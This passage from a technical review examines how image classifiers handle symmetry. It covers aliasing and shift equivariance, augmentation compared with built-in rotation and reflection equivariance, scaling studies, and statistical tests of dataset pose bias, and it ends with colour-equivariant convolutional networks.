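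Gruver and colleagues attribute the loss of shift equivariance to aliasing, the false patterns that appear when a grid is too coarse for the detail in an image. For example, on a row of eight samples, a wave with six cycles looks the same as one with two. When the image shifts, the false wave moves by the wrong distance and sometimes in the wrong direction, so the layer is no longer equivariant. Subsampling causes aliasing in CNNs, and cutting the image into patches causes it in vision transformers. The non-linear functions in both also contribute, because they create finer detail than the grid can represent.

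Blurring a CNN's feature maps before subsampling is a known way to make it more stable under shifts. This helped a ResNet-50, but larger models, more data and better training recipes helped more. One of those recipes relied heavily on mixing pairs of training images, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

Training can reduce a network's invariance to rotation even if more accurate trained networks are more invariant to it than less accurate ones. Bouchacourt and colleagues compared networks before and after training and found that training reduces invariance to rotation. Two other teams compared trained networks with one another. Gruver and colleagues found that more accurate models are more stable under small rotations, and Deng and colleagues found the same for quarter-turns across 150 ImageNet models, with a correlation of 0.93 between accuracy and effective invariance.

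Part of the correlation probably comes from confidence. On ImageNet-R, a test set of paintings, cartoons and other renditions, Deng and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with effective invariance and almost none with Jensen–Shannon divergence. They attribute the difference to hard images, where networks produce flat probabilities that look alike whether or not the network is invariant. The difference also means that, on such images, the link between invariance and accuracy depends on counting confidence as part of invariance.

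Ordinary training provides little rotation invariance. Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues (2025), in *Quick ViTs*, tested ImageNet vision transformers on randomly rotated images without having trained them on rotations. A model with 304 million weights lost 13.4 points of accuracy, and one with 632 million lost 12.6. Doubling the model's size hardly helped, presumably because ImageNet photographs are mostly upright.

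Training does not always make a model invariant to rotation, even when orientation is irrelevant to the task. Kvinge and colleagues trained four architectures to classify ships seen from above, which can point in any direction. In networks that started from random weights, the features became slightly less invariant to rotation during training. In networks pretrained on ImageNet, they became slightly more invariant, but remained less invariant than in the networks that started from random weights.

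Lin and colleagues used SEIS scores to measure invariance and equivariance across the layers of a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. Equivariance fell from layer to layer while invariance rose, and both settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the data. Training with small random rotations, shifts and changes of size raised the deepest layer's invariance from about 0.28 to 0.41 and its equivariance from 0.45 to 0.62. Bouchacourt and colleagues had found only slight effects from augmentation, but they trained with crops and flips and tested many other transformations. Lin and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of transformation, so a larger effect is to be expected.

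In SEIS, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet scored only 0.03 to 0.06 for invariance, while the final layers of the CNNs reached 0.14 to 0.28. The transformer's low scores don't necessarily contradict the earlier work, because Lin and colleagues scored only the features of the image patches. They left out the class token, an extra list of numbers that gathers information from all the patches and from which such models usually make their prediction. The prediction could still be invariant even though the patch features depend on where things are. That dependence is useful for tasks such as outlining objects.

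### What augmentation can teach a transformer

In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied which invariances a transformer can learn from a limited number of augmented copies. They trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes, each given as a set of point coordinates. They transformed the shapes in several ways and tested whether the predictions stayed the same.

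The transformers learned shifts, rotations and changes of size from few augmented copies. Combinations of these were harder to learn on a dataset of everyday objects. Transformations that alter angles, such as shears and uneven stretching, needed many more copies, and even then accuracy stayed lower. Augmentation therefore works better for some transformations than for others, even when none of them changes the label.

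The team traced the easy cases to operations that a transformer already performs. Its attention computes a score from the coordinates of two points, and that score determines how strongly one influences the other. In the simplest case the score is proportional to the dot product, which doesn't change when both points are rotated together. The points (1, 0) and (1, 1) have a dot product of 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. After a quarter-turn they become (0, 1) and (−1, 1), and their dot product is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 1, which is still 1. The trained networks only approximated this case, but their attention hardly changed when the team rotated a shape.

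For shifts, attention often settled on a single point, and the network in effect subtracted that point's position from the others. If all points move by the same amount, these differences stay the same, however large the movement. This helps explain why the learned invariances extended beyond the training range. Transformers trained on small transformations remained largely invariant when tested on larger ones, although shifts were the hardest case. DeepSets, a simpler network in which points don't interact before pooling, performed close to random guessing on the larger shifts.

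This result qualifies the conclusion that architecture matters little, because an architecture with no built-in invariance may still make some invariances much easier to learn. But the result doesn't transfer directly to photographs. A vision transformer receives patches of pixels, and Nordström and colleagues note that rotating the picture rearranges the patches and also rotates the content of each one. The dot product of two patches then stays the same only if the features of a rotated patch change in the right way, which an ordinary network would first have to learn.

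Augmentation is also less dependable on unfamiliar images. Gruver and colleagues found that models were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and even less so on medical images of tissue and retinas. The drop was similar for CNNs and vision transformers. For rotation, however, Kvinge and colleagues found that CNNs trained on rotated digits kept part of their invariance on other kinds of images, and that their features were nearly as invariant as those of networks with built-in rotation equivariance. The researchers still consider equivariant architectures the safer choice where invariance is critical and unfamiliar images are likely.

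### Building the symmetry in

Building mirror symmetry into a network can reduce computation, although equivariant networks have a reputation for being slow. A layer can split its features into a symmetric half, which stays the same when the picture is mirrored, and an antisymmetric half, which changes sign. An equivariant linear layer can't mix the two. If a symmetric feature contributed to an antisymmetric output, mirroring would leave that contribution unchanged when it should change sign. With four features, two of each kind, an ordinary linear layer needs 4 × 4 = 16 multiplications, while the equivariant layer needs 2 × 2 for each half, or 8 in total. *Flopping for FLOPs* (2025) uses this property to build ImageNet models with about half the usual number of weights and operations.

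Nordström and colleagues extended the method to the group of eight transformations generated by quarter-turns and mirror images. Their layers need 5.33 times fewer operations and 8 times fewer weights than ordinary ones. They used these layers in the first half of a vision transformer. After that, one version makes the features invariant, while a hybrid version drops the symmetry and continues with ordinary layers. The table compares the large models.

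| Model | Accuracy on upright images | Change on rotated images | Operations per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.6% | −12.6 points | 168 billion | 569 |
| Invariant | 84.7% | 0.0 points | 104 billion | 657 |
| Hybrid | 85.0% | −13.4 points | 102 billion | 660 |

The invariant model matched the ordinary one with 38 per cent fewer operations, but it ran only 15 per cent faster because current graphics processors handle small matrices less efficiently. The team expects the speed advantage to grow with model size.

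The team suggests that the hybrid gains its extra 0.3 points by using the fact that ImageNet photographs are upright. If a share q of the images in deployment resembles the rotated test set, the hybrid's accuracy is 85.0 − 13.4q, while the invariant model's remains 84.7. The invariant model is therefore more accurate once q exceeds 0.3/13.4, or about 2 per cent. In a further test on white blood cells, which have no natural orientation, an invariant model beat the ordinary one on most measures.

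This comparison favours architecture, because the ordinary model had never trained on rotated images. Augmentation would have closed some of the gap. Gruver and colleagues took a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary images and trained it further on handwritten digits at every angle. Its error rate was 1.14 per cent, lower than that of several networks designed for rotation, although the best of those achieved 0.68 per cent.

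Built-in symmetry also covers only the transformations the designer specified. The invariant model is guaranteed to give the same answer after a quarter-turn, but not after a 10° tilt. Rotations smaller than a quarter-turn don't map pixels exactly onto pixels, so even a network designed for them is only approximately equivariant. In Kvinge and colleagues' networks for 45° turns, equivariance weakened from block to block, probably because small errors from resampling the image accumulated.

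### Does scale make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

If large models can learn symmetries from data, building them in may be wasted effort. *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) tested this with networks that predict how rigid objects move and collide. The symmetry is exact in this problem because the laws of motion are the same in every position and orientation. The paper compared an ordinary transformer with one that had equivariance to shifts, rotations and reflections built in.

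With little data, the equivariant transformer did much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap, but only when the ordinary transformer trained on the same examples thousands of times, each time in a new orientation. When there was enough data that each example was used only once, augmentation made no difference.

The equivariant model kept an advantage even then. For the same amount of computation, its error was about half that of the ordinary model, across budgets from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. The team fitted the error L to the computation C with these formulas:

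- Ordinary transformer: L = 1.03 / C^0.268
- Equivariant transformer: L = 0.14 / C^0.236

Taken literally, the formulas imply that the advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to 1.8 over this range and disappears near 10²⁷ operations. But the exponents are too uncertain to support this extrapolation, and the data are also consistent with a constant advantage. A more practical limitation is that the team counted theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and ordinary transformers are easier to run efficiently.

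Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, reached a stronger conclusion. They trained networks on 34 million examples to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms. The equivariant networks' error fell with a larger exponent as computation increased, so their advantage grew with scale. For example, if one network's error falls as 1/C^0.2 and another's as 1/C^0.3, where C is the amount of computation, then ten times more computation cuts the first error to 63 per cent of its previous value and the second to 50 per cent. The pattern also held when they measured computation by training time instead of operations, which answers one objection to Brehmer and colleagues' result.

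The researchers also tested two less demanding substitutes for built-in symmetry. Adding a training term that penalised the network for breaking the symmetry didn't bring the same benefit. Averaging predictions over several rotated copies of each input lowered the error by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged. However, the networks differed in more than their symmetry, so the clearest evidence comes from a single equivariant design, whose exponent improved when it could represent directions in finer detail. The unconstrained network was also not a transformer, because ordinary transformers had been unstable on this task.

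Two papers from 2026 report more mixed results. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures*, a study of fluid flow, found equivariance most useful for small models with little data and less important for very large ones. One of its equivariant designs did worse than ordinary networks at every dataset size, so how a symmetry is built in matters too. The tutorial *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* cites work suggesting that exact symmetry can limit models' performance as data grows. It also describes a case where, contrary to the usual expectation, augmentation gave better accuracy with little data, while a form of built-in equivariance improved faster as data increased. The tutorial calls for more systematic side-by-side comparisons.

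The case for built-in symmetry is weaker for photographs than in physics, because most photographed objects have an upright position and molecules don't. A symmetric architecture can't use this regularity, which explains the hybrid's small lead on ImageNet. Scale doesn't let a developer choose which invariances a model gains, because more data of the same kind makes the model steadier under the changes that the data already contains. To get quarter-turn invariance from upright photographs, the developer has to add rotated images or build the symmetry in, and only built-in symmetry holds exactly for images outside the training data.

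## How can a dataset's bias be measured, and should the model keep it?

The second assumption behind a chosen invariance is that transformed images will occur when the classifier is in use. A developer often has only the training set to judge this by, so it helps to measure how strongly that set favours some poses over others. Looking through a few hundred pictures reveals obvious biases, such as upright mugs, but it doesn't measure how strong they are, and people miss some regularities that a network can find.

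### Telling original images from transformed ones

Lawrence and colleagues measure symmetry bias with a classifier. Their test needs no labels and has four steps:

1. Divide the images at random into two equal halves.
2. Transform each image in one half by a random member of the group, such as one of the four quarter-turns, and leave the other half alone.
3. Train a small network to tell which half an image belongs to.
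4. Measure the network's accuracy on held-out images prepared in the same way. This accuracy is the score m.

If all four poses are equally common, turning pictures at random doesn't change the dataset as a whole, so the network can only guess which ones were turned, and m is about 50 per cent. If every picture is upright, the network can recognise the turned ones.

For a group of r transformations, the best possible score on the orbit of one image is

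m = 1 − ½ Σ min(1/r, θ_i)

where θ_i is the share of the original images in pose i. To see why, pick a test image at random. The chance that it comes from the untouched half and shows pose i is ½ × θ_i. The chance that it comes from the transformed half and shows pose i is ½ × 1/r, because random turns make all poses equally common there. The best guess for each pose is the more likely half, so the smaller of the two chances is the chance of a mistake. Adding up the mistakes and subtracting them from 1 gives m. For quarter-turns, r is 4:

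| Shares of the four poses | Σ min(¼, θ_i) | m |
|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25 and 25% | 1.00 | 50% |
| 50, 50, 0 and 0% | 0.50 | 75% |
| 85, 5, 5 and 5% | 0.40 | 80% |
| 100, 0, 0 and 0% | 0.25 | 87.5% |

The last row describes canonicalised data, in which each object appears in only one pose. The score there is at most 87.5 per cent, because a quarter of the random turns are by 0° and leave the image upright. This maximum depends on the group, so a score of 80 per cent indicates a strong bias for quarter-turns but a weaker one for rotations by any angle, where the maximum is 100 per cent. On MNIST, m was 86.9 per cent for quarter-turns, so the digits are almost perfectly canonicalised.

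With rotations by any angle, a dataset that used two fixed poses could also score close to 100 per cent. To distinguish this case from a single fixed pose, Lawrence and colleagues trained another network to predict the angle by which they had rotated each example. This is possible only if the unrotated pose is always the same.

A high score is stronger evidence of bias than a low score is of its absence. Lawrence and colleagues show this with two interleaved spirals of points, a toy dataset adapted from Wang and colleagues. Each point lies on one of two levels, and the transformation swaps the levels. When one spiral lies entirely on the upper level and the other on the lower, the data is perfectly canonicalised and the ideal score is 75 per cent. The network scored about 50 per cent because it could detect a swapped point only by first identifying which spiral the point belonged to. A score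 near 50 per cent therefore means that a small network detected no bias, but a subtle bias may still exist.

### What the test finds in photographs

Horizontal flipping, one of the most common augmentations, treats a photograph and its mirror image as about equally likely. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption by training a ResNet-50 to tell photographs from their mirror images. They used 700,000 Instagram pictures of people and also tested on more varied photographs from Flickr.

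| Preparation of the pictures | Accuracy on Instagram | Accuracy on Flickr |
|---|---|---|
| Resized | 92% | 57% |
| Cropped at random | 80% | 59% |
| Cropped at random, no pictures with text | 74% | 55% |

Some of the remaining clues are easy to explain. People tend to wear watches on the left wrist, and shirts usually button on a consistent side. Left and right hands look different, but a hand on its own is no clue because photographs show both about equally often.

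These percentages aren't directly comparable with m, because the team mirrored every picture in the second half instead of a random selection. For an ideal network, an accuracy of a in their test corresponds to m = ¼ + a/2. The 80 per cent for cropped pictures would correspond to an m of 65 per cent, on a scale from 50 to 75.

Part of the 92 per cent accuracy came from traces of JPEG compression near the edges and corners of the pictures, not from the scenes. Random cropping removed the most obvious traces, but Lin, Sun and colleagues show that a camera's colour processing and JPEG compression together can leave an asymmetry that survives cropping. Anyone who runs such a test on photographs should therefore check what the network relies on, as they did with heat maps of the regions that contributed most to each answer.

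Quarter-turns are much easier to detect than mirroring, since most photographs have an obvious way up. *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations* (2018) uses this to train a network to recognise which of the four quarter-turns a photograph shows. The learned features could then be used to classify small photographs with 89 per cent accuracy. Position can also be biased, and *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) measures this bias with Position-SHAP.

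### Kernel tests of symmetry

Statistical tests can detect the same bias without training a network. *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry* (Chiu and Bloem-Reddy, 2023) describes tests that compare a sample with randomly transformed copies of itself. They measure the difference with a kernel, a formula K(x, y) for how similar two inputs are.

The test also shows whether chance could explain the difference. It gives every image a new random pose, recomputes the difference and repeats this many times. If the dataset is symmetric, the real sample should look like one of these random versions. If k of the B random versions have a difference at least as large as the real sample's, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if none of 99 random versions has a difference that large, p is 0.01.

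Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Kernel Statistical Test of Invariance*, look at one transformation g at a time. For two images x and x′ drawn independently from the data, the squared distance between the dataset and its transformed version is

2 × average of K(x, x′) − 2 × average of K(x, gx′)

As an example, suppose the kernel equals 1 for identical images and 0 otherwise, and the dataset contains one digit in up to four poses. For a 90° turn, the formula gives 0 if the four poses are equally common, 1.28 if their shares are 85, 5, 5 and 5 per cent, and 2 if only one pose occurs. These values rank the datasets in the same order as m, but they are harder to interpret because their scale depends on the kernel.

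A dataset could be symmetric under most transformations in a group but not under a few. Finding the transformation that makes the largest difference can be computationally intractable, but Soleymani and colleagues prove that the largest difference is at most four times the average over random transformations. The average is easy to estimate by random sampling, so a large asymmetry can be detected without finding the transformation that causes it. For a finite group, it is also enough to test transformations that generate all the others, such as the single 90° turn. But small deviations can add up over repeated turns, so this test may need many more images. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Testing of Invariance* extends the approach to several other measures of difference and gives guarantees on how often the tests will miss an asymmetry of a given size.

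According to *Randomization Tests for Conditional Group Symmetry* (2024), a kernel test's ability to detect asymmetry depends heavily on the kernel's settings. Lawrence and colleagues compared their classifier with three kernels on simulated configurations of the benzene molecule. Two kernels based on distances between nearby atoms gave similar results to the classifier, while a cruder one based on averages and covariances gave less sensible results. The classifier needs no kernel and is fairly insensitive to its own design. On the QM9 set of molecules, networks with between 27,000 and 3.2 million weights all scored from 98.0 to 98.7 per cent. But the classifier needs enough training data, and it learned much more slowly from 1,000 molecules than from the full set.

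Chiu and Bloem-Reddy also provide a test of the first assumption, that the transformation leaves the label unchanged. It checks whether an input's pose gives any information about its label once the orbit is known. On canonicalised data this test can't find a problem, because the data contain only one pose per orbit. The designer then has to judge from knowledge of the task whether the transformation would change the label.

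### Does the pose predict the label?

A strong bias helps a classifier if the pose carries information about the label, as it does for a printed 6 and 9, but it doesn't necessarily help otherwise. Lawrence and colleagues therefore propose a second metric, t, which compares how well a network predicts the label from the pose alone before and after they randomise the poses.

The method first assigns a pose to each input. For quarter-turns, a small network with random weights processes all four rotations of an image, and the rotation with the highest output determines the pose. Turning the image by 180° changes its assigned pose by 180°. If an upright 9 has the same shape as an upright 6 turned by 180°, the two therefore get opposite poses, which distinguish them.

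A second network then learns to predict the label from the pose, with an average error L. The team repeats this with randomly transformed inputs, whose poses carry no information, and gets an error L_rot. The metric is

t = L_rot / L

A value of 1 means that the original poses don't help. When performance is measured by accuracy instead of error, the ratio is inverted. On ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 computer-designed 3D shapes in 40 categories, the pose alone gave 12.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 8.9 per cent after randomisation, so t was 1.41.

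The metric t is less reliable than m. It worked poorly on MNIST, partly because a network can match four poses with at most four of the ten digits. Continuous rotations cause the opposite problem, because the assigned angles can be so specific that the second network recognises individual objects from them. Lawrence and colleagues haven't established a value of t above which invariance becomes harmful.

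### What training on rotated copies does to accuracy

Lawrence and colleagues trained networks with and without random rotation and tested each on ordinary and rotated examples. They used quarter-turns for MNIST and 3D rotations for ModelNet40.

| Training examples | Test examples | MNIST | ModelNet40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 98.8% | 78.1% |
| Rotated | Ordinary | 97.6% | 62.0% |
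| Rotated | Rotated | 97.6% | 62.4% |
| Ordinary | Rotated | 40.7% | 16.9% |

The model trained without rotation was 1.2 points more accurate on ordinary digits but 56.9 points less accurate on rotated ones. Its 40.7 per cent accuracy on the rotated set overstates how well it handled rotation, because about a quarter of the randomly rotated digits were still upright. If its accuracy on those stayed at 98.8 per cent, it was only about 21 per cent on the rest. Accuracy fell most for digits such as 6 and 9, and less for 0 and 8, which look similar after a half-turn.

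A developer who used only the ordinary test set would never see this failure, because the test set has the same bias as the training set. A certificate computed on those images would not reveal it either.

The bias helped much more on ModelNet40, where training with rotations lowered accuracy on ordinary shapes by 16 points. The usual version of this dataset is aligned in advance, and its m was 93.9 per cent. But a high m didn't always mean that augmentation would hurt. The table adds results from two sets of molecules, QM9 and QM7b, for which the networks predicted physical properties.

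| Task | m | t | Effect of rotation in training, on ordinary test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelNet40, category | 93.9% | 1.41 | Accuracy fell by 16 points |
| QM9, size of the dipole moment | 98.3% | 1.02 | Error fell by 11% |
| QM9, energy gap | 98.3% | 1.05 | Error fell by 5% |
| QM9, heat capacity | 98.3% | 1.05 | Error rose by 3% |
| QM7b, dipole moment as a vector | 89.7% | 1.03 | Error fell by 48% |

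The dipole moment describes how electric charge is distributed across a molecule. The 3 per cent rise for heat capacity is within the variation between training runs. Augmentation therefore either helped or made little difference on the molecular tasks shown, despite the strong bias.

One explanation is that the alignment of the molecules had little to do with the properties. The team tested this by turning each QM7b molecule so that its dipole moment pointed along a fixed axis, which raised t to 3.54. The error of an ordinary network without augmentation fell from 0.100 with the original alignment to 0.037, while the equivariant network's error stayed at 0.041. The molecules and the task hadn't changed, so the difference must come from how informative the poses were.

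This doesn't explain why augmentation improved results on data without rotated molecules. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that small parts of a molecule occur at many angles even if whole molecules don't. When they cut the QM9 molecules into fragments, m fell from 98.3 to 65.9 per cent. For ModelNet40 shapes, m was 55.6 per cent for groups of 10 neighbouring points, compared with 96.6 per cent for all 1,024 points. A network that recognises a part at any angle can use examples of it from the whole dataset. The team presents this as a hypothesis, and neither dataset contains photographs, but something similar could happen in images, where edges and corners occur at more angles than whole objects.

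### Why a correct invariance can help or hurt

In linear regression, one can calculate when augmentation helps. Suppose a model predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features, of which only d0 are invariant. The correct answer depends only on those d0 features, plus random noise with variance σ², so it is right to assume that the answer is invariant. Lawrence and colleagues ask whether imposing invariance still reduces the error on new data with the same bias as the training data.

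In the under-parameterised case, there are more training examples, n, than features. With normally distributed features and no penalty on large weights, the expected errors are:

- Without augmentation: σ² × d / (n − d − 1)
- With unlimited augmentation: σ² × d0 / (n − d0 − 1)

For n = 100, d = 50 and d0 = 10, the ordinary model's error is 50σ²/49, or about 1.02σ². Augmentation reduces it to 10σ²/89, or about 0.11σ², which is about a ninth as large. The ordinary model has to estimate 40 weights whose correct value is zero, and each estimate picks up some noise. Augmentation removes those weights, which helps however biased the poses are.

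Averaging a finished model's predictions over all transformed versions of an input differs from augmenting the data during training. *The High Cost of Data Augmentation for Learning Equivariant Models* (2026) makes this distinction for least-squares fitting. Suppose the correct answer is a, an invariant feature, and a second feature b is almost equal to a in the training data. A model that predicts 3a − 2b is then nearly right on that data. If the transformation reverses the sign of b, averaging over both versions cancels b and leaves 3a, three times the correct answer. Lawrence and colleagues show that this error can grow without limit as the invariant and non-invariant features become more strongly correlated. Augmentation during training avoids it because the model learns the weight of a without relying on b.

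The over-parameterised case, with more features than examples, is closer to modern neural networks. Many sets of weights then fit the training data perfectly, and the analysis assumes that training picks the set with the smallest weights. Lawrence and colleagues study data in which some invariant features are strongly correlated with non-invariant ones. Let c be the number of these correlated pairs divided by the number of examples, and g the number of features the model can use divided by the number of examples. If c is below 1 and the correlation is nearly perfect, their results give an error of about

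σ² × α / (1 − α), where α = c + (1 − c)² / (g − c)

For example, a dataset might have 100 examples and 500 features, of which 200 are invariant, with 50 correlated pairs. Without augmentation, c is 0.5 and g is 5, so α is 0.56 and the error is 1.25σ². Augmentation leaves only the invariant features, so g falls to 2 and α rises to 0.67. The error rises by 60 per cent to 2σ², even though the invariance is correct. In the team's simulations with these sizes, augmentation also did worse when the correlation was strong.

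The model fits every training answer exactly, including its noise. Extra features that vary little in the data can absorb some of this noise without much effect on new predictions. Augmentation removes many of these features and pushes more of the noise into features that matter for those predictions.

Correctly labelled extra examples can increase a model's error even without symmetry bias. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with three features. The correct weights of the first two are 2 and 0, and the only training example has zeros for both, so the fit with the smallest weights sets both weights to 0. Adding a correctly labelled example where both features equal 1 forces the two weights to add up to 2, and the smallest solution is 1 and 1. If the features are uncorrelated, with an average of 0 and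 variances of 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 4 to 11. The first weight is closer to correct, but the second is now wrong, and its error counts for more because that feature varies more.

This harm disappears once the extra examples determine all the weights. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Raghunathan and colleagues likewise found that training on images deliberately altered to be difficult lowered accuracy less as the training set grew. They also reduced the drop in accuracy by adding unlabelled images and training the network to keep its predictions on them close to those of an ordinary network. This improved accuracy on both ordinary and altered images, including rotated ones.

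Building the invariance into the architecture also discards the information in the poses. Lawrence and colleagues prove that an equivariant network trained by gradient descent ends up with the same weights however each training example is rotated, so it can't learn from the fact that most of them were upright.

### When to keep the bias

Whether a model should keep a bias depends on whether the bias predicts the label and whether it will persist in deployment.

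| | The bias will persist | The bias will not persist |
|---|---|---|
| **It predicts the label** | Keep it. Train on ordinary images and don't impose the invariance. | Remove it with augmentation or a suitable architecture, even if the ordinary test score falls. |
| **It doesn't predict the label** | Try both and choose by validation accuracy. Invariance may still help the model learn. | Impose the invariance. It costs little and prevents failures on new poses. |

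A model that reads printed forms belongs in the top left cell if the forms always enter the scanner the same way up, because orientation separates 6 from 9. If people photograph the forms with a phone held at any angle, the task moves to the top right cell. A rotation-invariant model would still confuse the two digits, so the system needs another clue to the orientation, such as the surrounding text.

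Knowing the source of a bias helps predict whether it will persist. The alignment of the molecules in QM9 has been traced to the software that generated them, so molecules from another program may be aligned differently. Mugs on a shelf are upright for a physical reason, so they will probably continue to appear upright in images as long as the camera is upright too.

A sample of unlabelled images from where the model will be used gives better evidence. The developer can compute m for the sample and compare it with the training set's m. If the sample's m is much lower, its poses are more varied. Equal values don't show that the poses match, because a set of upright images and a set of upside-down ones have the same m. A classifier trained to distinguish the sample from the training set would detect that difference, but it would also detect changes in camera or background.

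Often the bias will persist for most images but not all. Suppose a share q of the images in deployment has random rotations. From the four accuracies in the earlier table, augmentation gives the higher overall accuracy when

q > loss on ordinary images / (loss on ordinary images + gain on rotated images)

For MNIST, the threshold is 1.2 / (1.2 + 56.9), or about 2 per cent. For ModelNet40, it is 16.2 / (16.2 + 45.5), or about 26 per cent. The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, so a developer should use a lower threshold if errors on rotated objects are more dangerous.

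The network that learned to tell original images from rotated ones can also be used to augment data selectively. For each training image, Lawrence and colleagues allowed only the rotations to which the network assigned at least a 45 per cent probability of being original. They tested this on three versions of a set of 1,000 MNIST images, with no digits rotated, all digits rotated, or only the 3s, 4s and 5s rotated. In each version, selective augmentation performed close to the better of full augmentation and no augmentation. The method keeps whatever bias the training images have, so it suits cases where the training poses match those in deployment.

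## Should a classifier ignore colour?

Colour helps a classifier judge whether a banana is ripe, but not which model a car is. In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) distinguish colour that belongs to an object's identity from colour that comes from lighting or chance. A flower photographed at sunset involves both, because petal colour helps identify the species and the evening light alters that colour.

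Classifiers often rely on colour even when they could do without it. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found that the accuracy of a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet fell from 73.9 to 62.4 per cent when they converted the test photographs to greyscale. The network had trained on colour photographs, so the drop doesn't show that the task needs colour. In *Learning Color Equivariant Representations*, Yang, O'Mahony and Allen-Blanchette (2024) trained networks on greyscale pictures instead. On six sets of photographs, including cars and pets, the error rates were at most 1.2 points higher or lower than those of networks trained in colour.

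Kihara and colleagues also trained a second network to imitate one that had learned from an event camera, which records changes in brightness but no colour. The second network lost only 5.1 points of accuracy when the images were in greyscale, but its accuracy on colour images was lower, at 69.7 per cent. If a share q of the images in deployment is grey, the ordinary network's accuracy is 73.9 − 11.5q and the second network's is 69.7 − 5.1q. The second network is therefore more accurate only if more than about two thirds of the images are grey.

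### Four ways to handle colour

| Choice | What the network can still use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Leave colour alone | All colour information | It may rely on colours that change in deployment |
| Convert to greyscale | Brightness | It can't separate classes that differ only in hue |
| Jitter colours in training | Colour differences that survive the jitter | The designer has to choose a suitable range |
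| Build in hue equivariance | All hue information, unless the network pools over it | It needs more computation |

It is reasonable not to train a classifier to ignore colour when the training images already contain the colours that will appear in use. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a dataset of photographed house numbers, which vary widely in hue. Ordinary networks handled inverted colours on this dataset, and a network trained for hue changes did worse.

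Colour jitter randomly changes the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of training images, and the range of these changes affects accuracy. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) tested this in self-supervised learning. Removing the usual jitter raised accuracy on Flowers-102, a set of photographs of 102 kinds of flower, by 12.75 points. Restricting the jitter to the colours of realistic light sources worked even better, beating no jitter by 5.38 points on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of 100 kinds of object. Realistic jitter imitates changes the classifier will probably meet, such as a warmer lamp, without turning yellow flowers blue.

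### How colour-equivariant convolution works

Lengyel and colleagues share filters across hues, as an ordinary convolution shares them across positions. A pixel's red, green and blue values are the coordinates of a point in a cube. Greys lie on the diagonal from black (0, 0, 0) to white (1, 1, 1). A hue shift rotates the colours about this diagonal, so greys do not change.

For a rotation by an angle θ, let a = (1 − cos θ)/3 and b = sin θ/√3. The new red value is

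R′ = (cos θ + a)R + (a − b)G + (a + b)B

The formulas for green and blue use the same three weights, shifted one place each time. At 120° the weights are 0, 0 and 1, so the rotation only reorders the channels, from (R, G, B) to (B, R, G). Red becomes green, green becomes blue and blue becomes red.

The first layer makes n copies of each learned filter, with hues 360/n degrees apart, and applies all of them to the image. In the example below, n = 3 and the filter covers a single pixel. Its weights are (1, 0, 0), so it responds to red, and the other two copies respond to green and blue.

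| Pixel | Red copy | Green copy | Blue copy | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| After a 120° hue shift (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The hue shift moves the responses by one place, so the layer is equivariant. Rotating the pixel has the same effect on the response as rotating the filter the other way, and the layer already contains that rotated filter. A real filter covers several pixels and can respond to a shape, such as the edge of a red petal. Its copies respond to the same edge in green and blue, even if the training set contains few green or blue petals.

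Later layers keep n values for each feature, one per hue. Their filters combine these values using weights that shift through the same cycle, which preserves the equivariance. The network can then take the maximum over the n hues at the end, which makes its answer invariant to the n shifts. Without this pooling, the final layer can use hue but can also learn to depend on it. When Lengyel and colleagues removed the pooling from a network trained on flowers, the network was no more robust to hue shifts than an ordinary one.

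The equivariance is only approximate for colours near the edge of the RGB range. Rotating pure red (1, 0, 0) by 60° gives (0.67, 0.67, −0.33), but an image can't store a negative value, so the software clips it to 0. Rotating the result back gives (0.89, 0.22, 0.22), a paler red. The rotated filters aren't clipped, so they no longer match the shifted image exactly. Shifts of 120° avoid the problem because they only swap channels.

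Yang and colleagues avoid clipping at other angles by shifting the hue of the image instead of the filters. They use the hue, saturation and luminance (HSL) colour space, which stores hue as an angle, so every shift is reversible. With four hues, this reduced the equivariance error by a factor of more than 1,000. Accuracy improved less, with the classification error on computer-generated shapes in unfamiliar colours falling from 0.6 per cent to zero. An ordinary CNN misclassified 51 per cent of these shapes.

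The extra copies also require more computation. Lengyel and colleagues' fully equivariant ResNet-18 needed 10.3 billion multiply-add operations per image, compared with 3.6 billion for the ordinary version. To keep the number of weights about equal, they made the layers narrower, which can reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, the fully equivariant network scored 66.9 per cent and the ordinary one 69.7. A hybrid that used equivariant layers only in the first two of its four stages scored 70.0.

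### When colour is part of the label

A classifier that ignores colour has to fail on Long-tailed ColorMNIST. Lengyel and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue and trained networks to identify both the digit and its colour, which gives 30 classes. The 1,514 training images were spread very unevenly across the classes, so a digit could be common in one colour and rare in another. The test set had 250 images of every class.

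| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hue-equivariant, no pooling | 91.35% |
| Ordinary | 71.59% |
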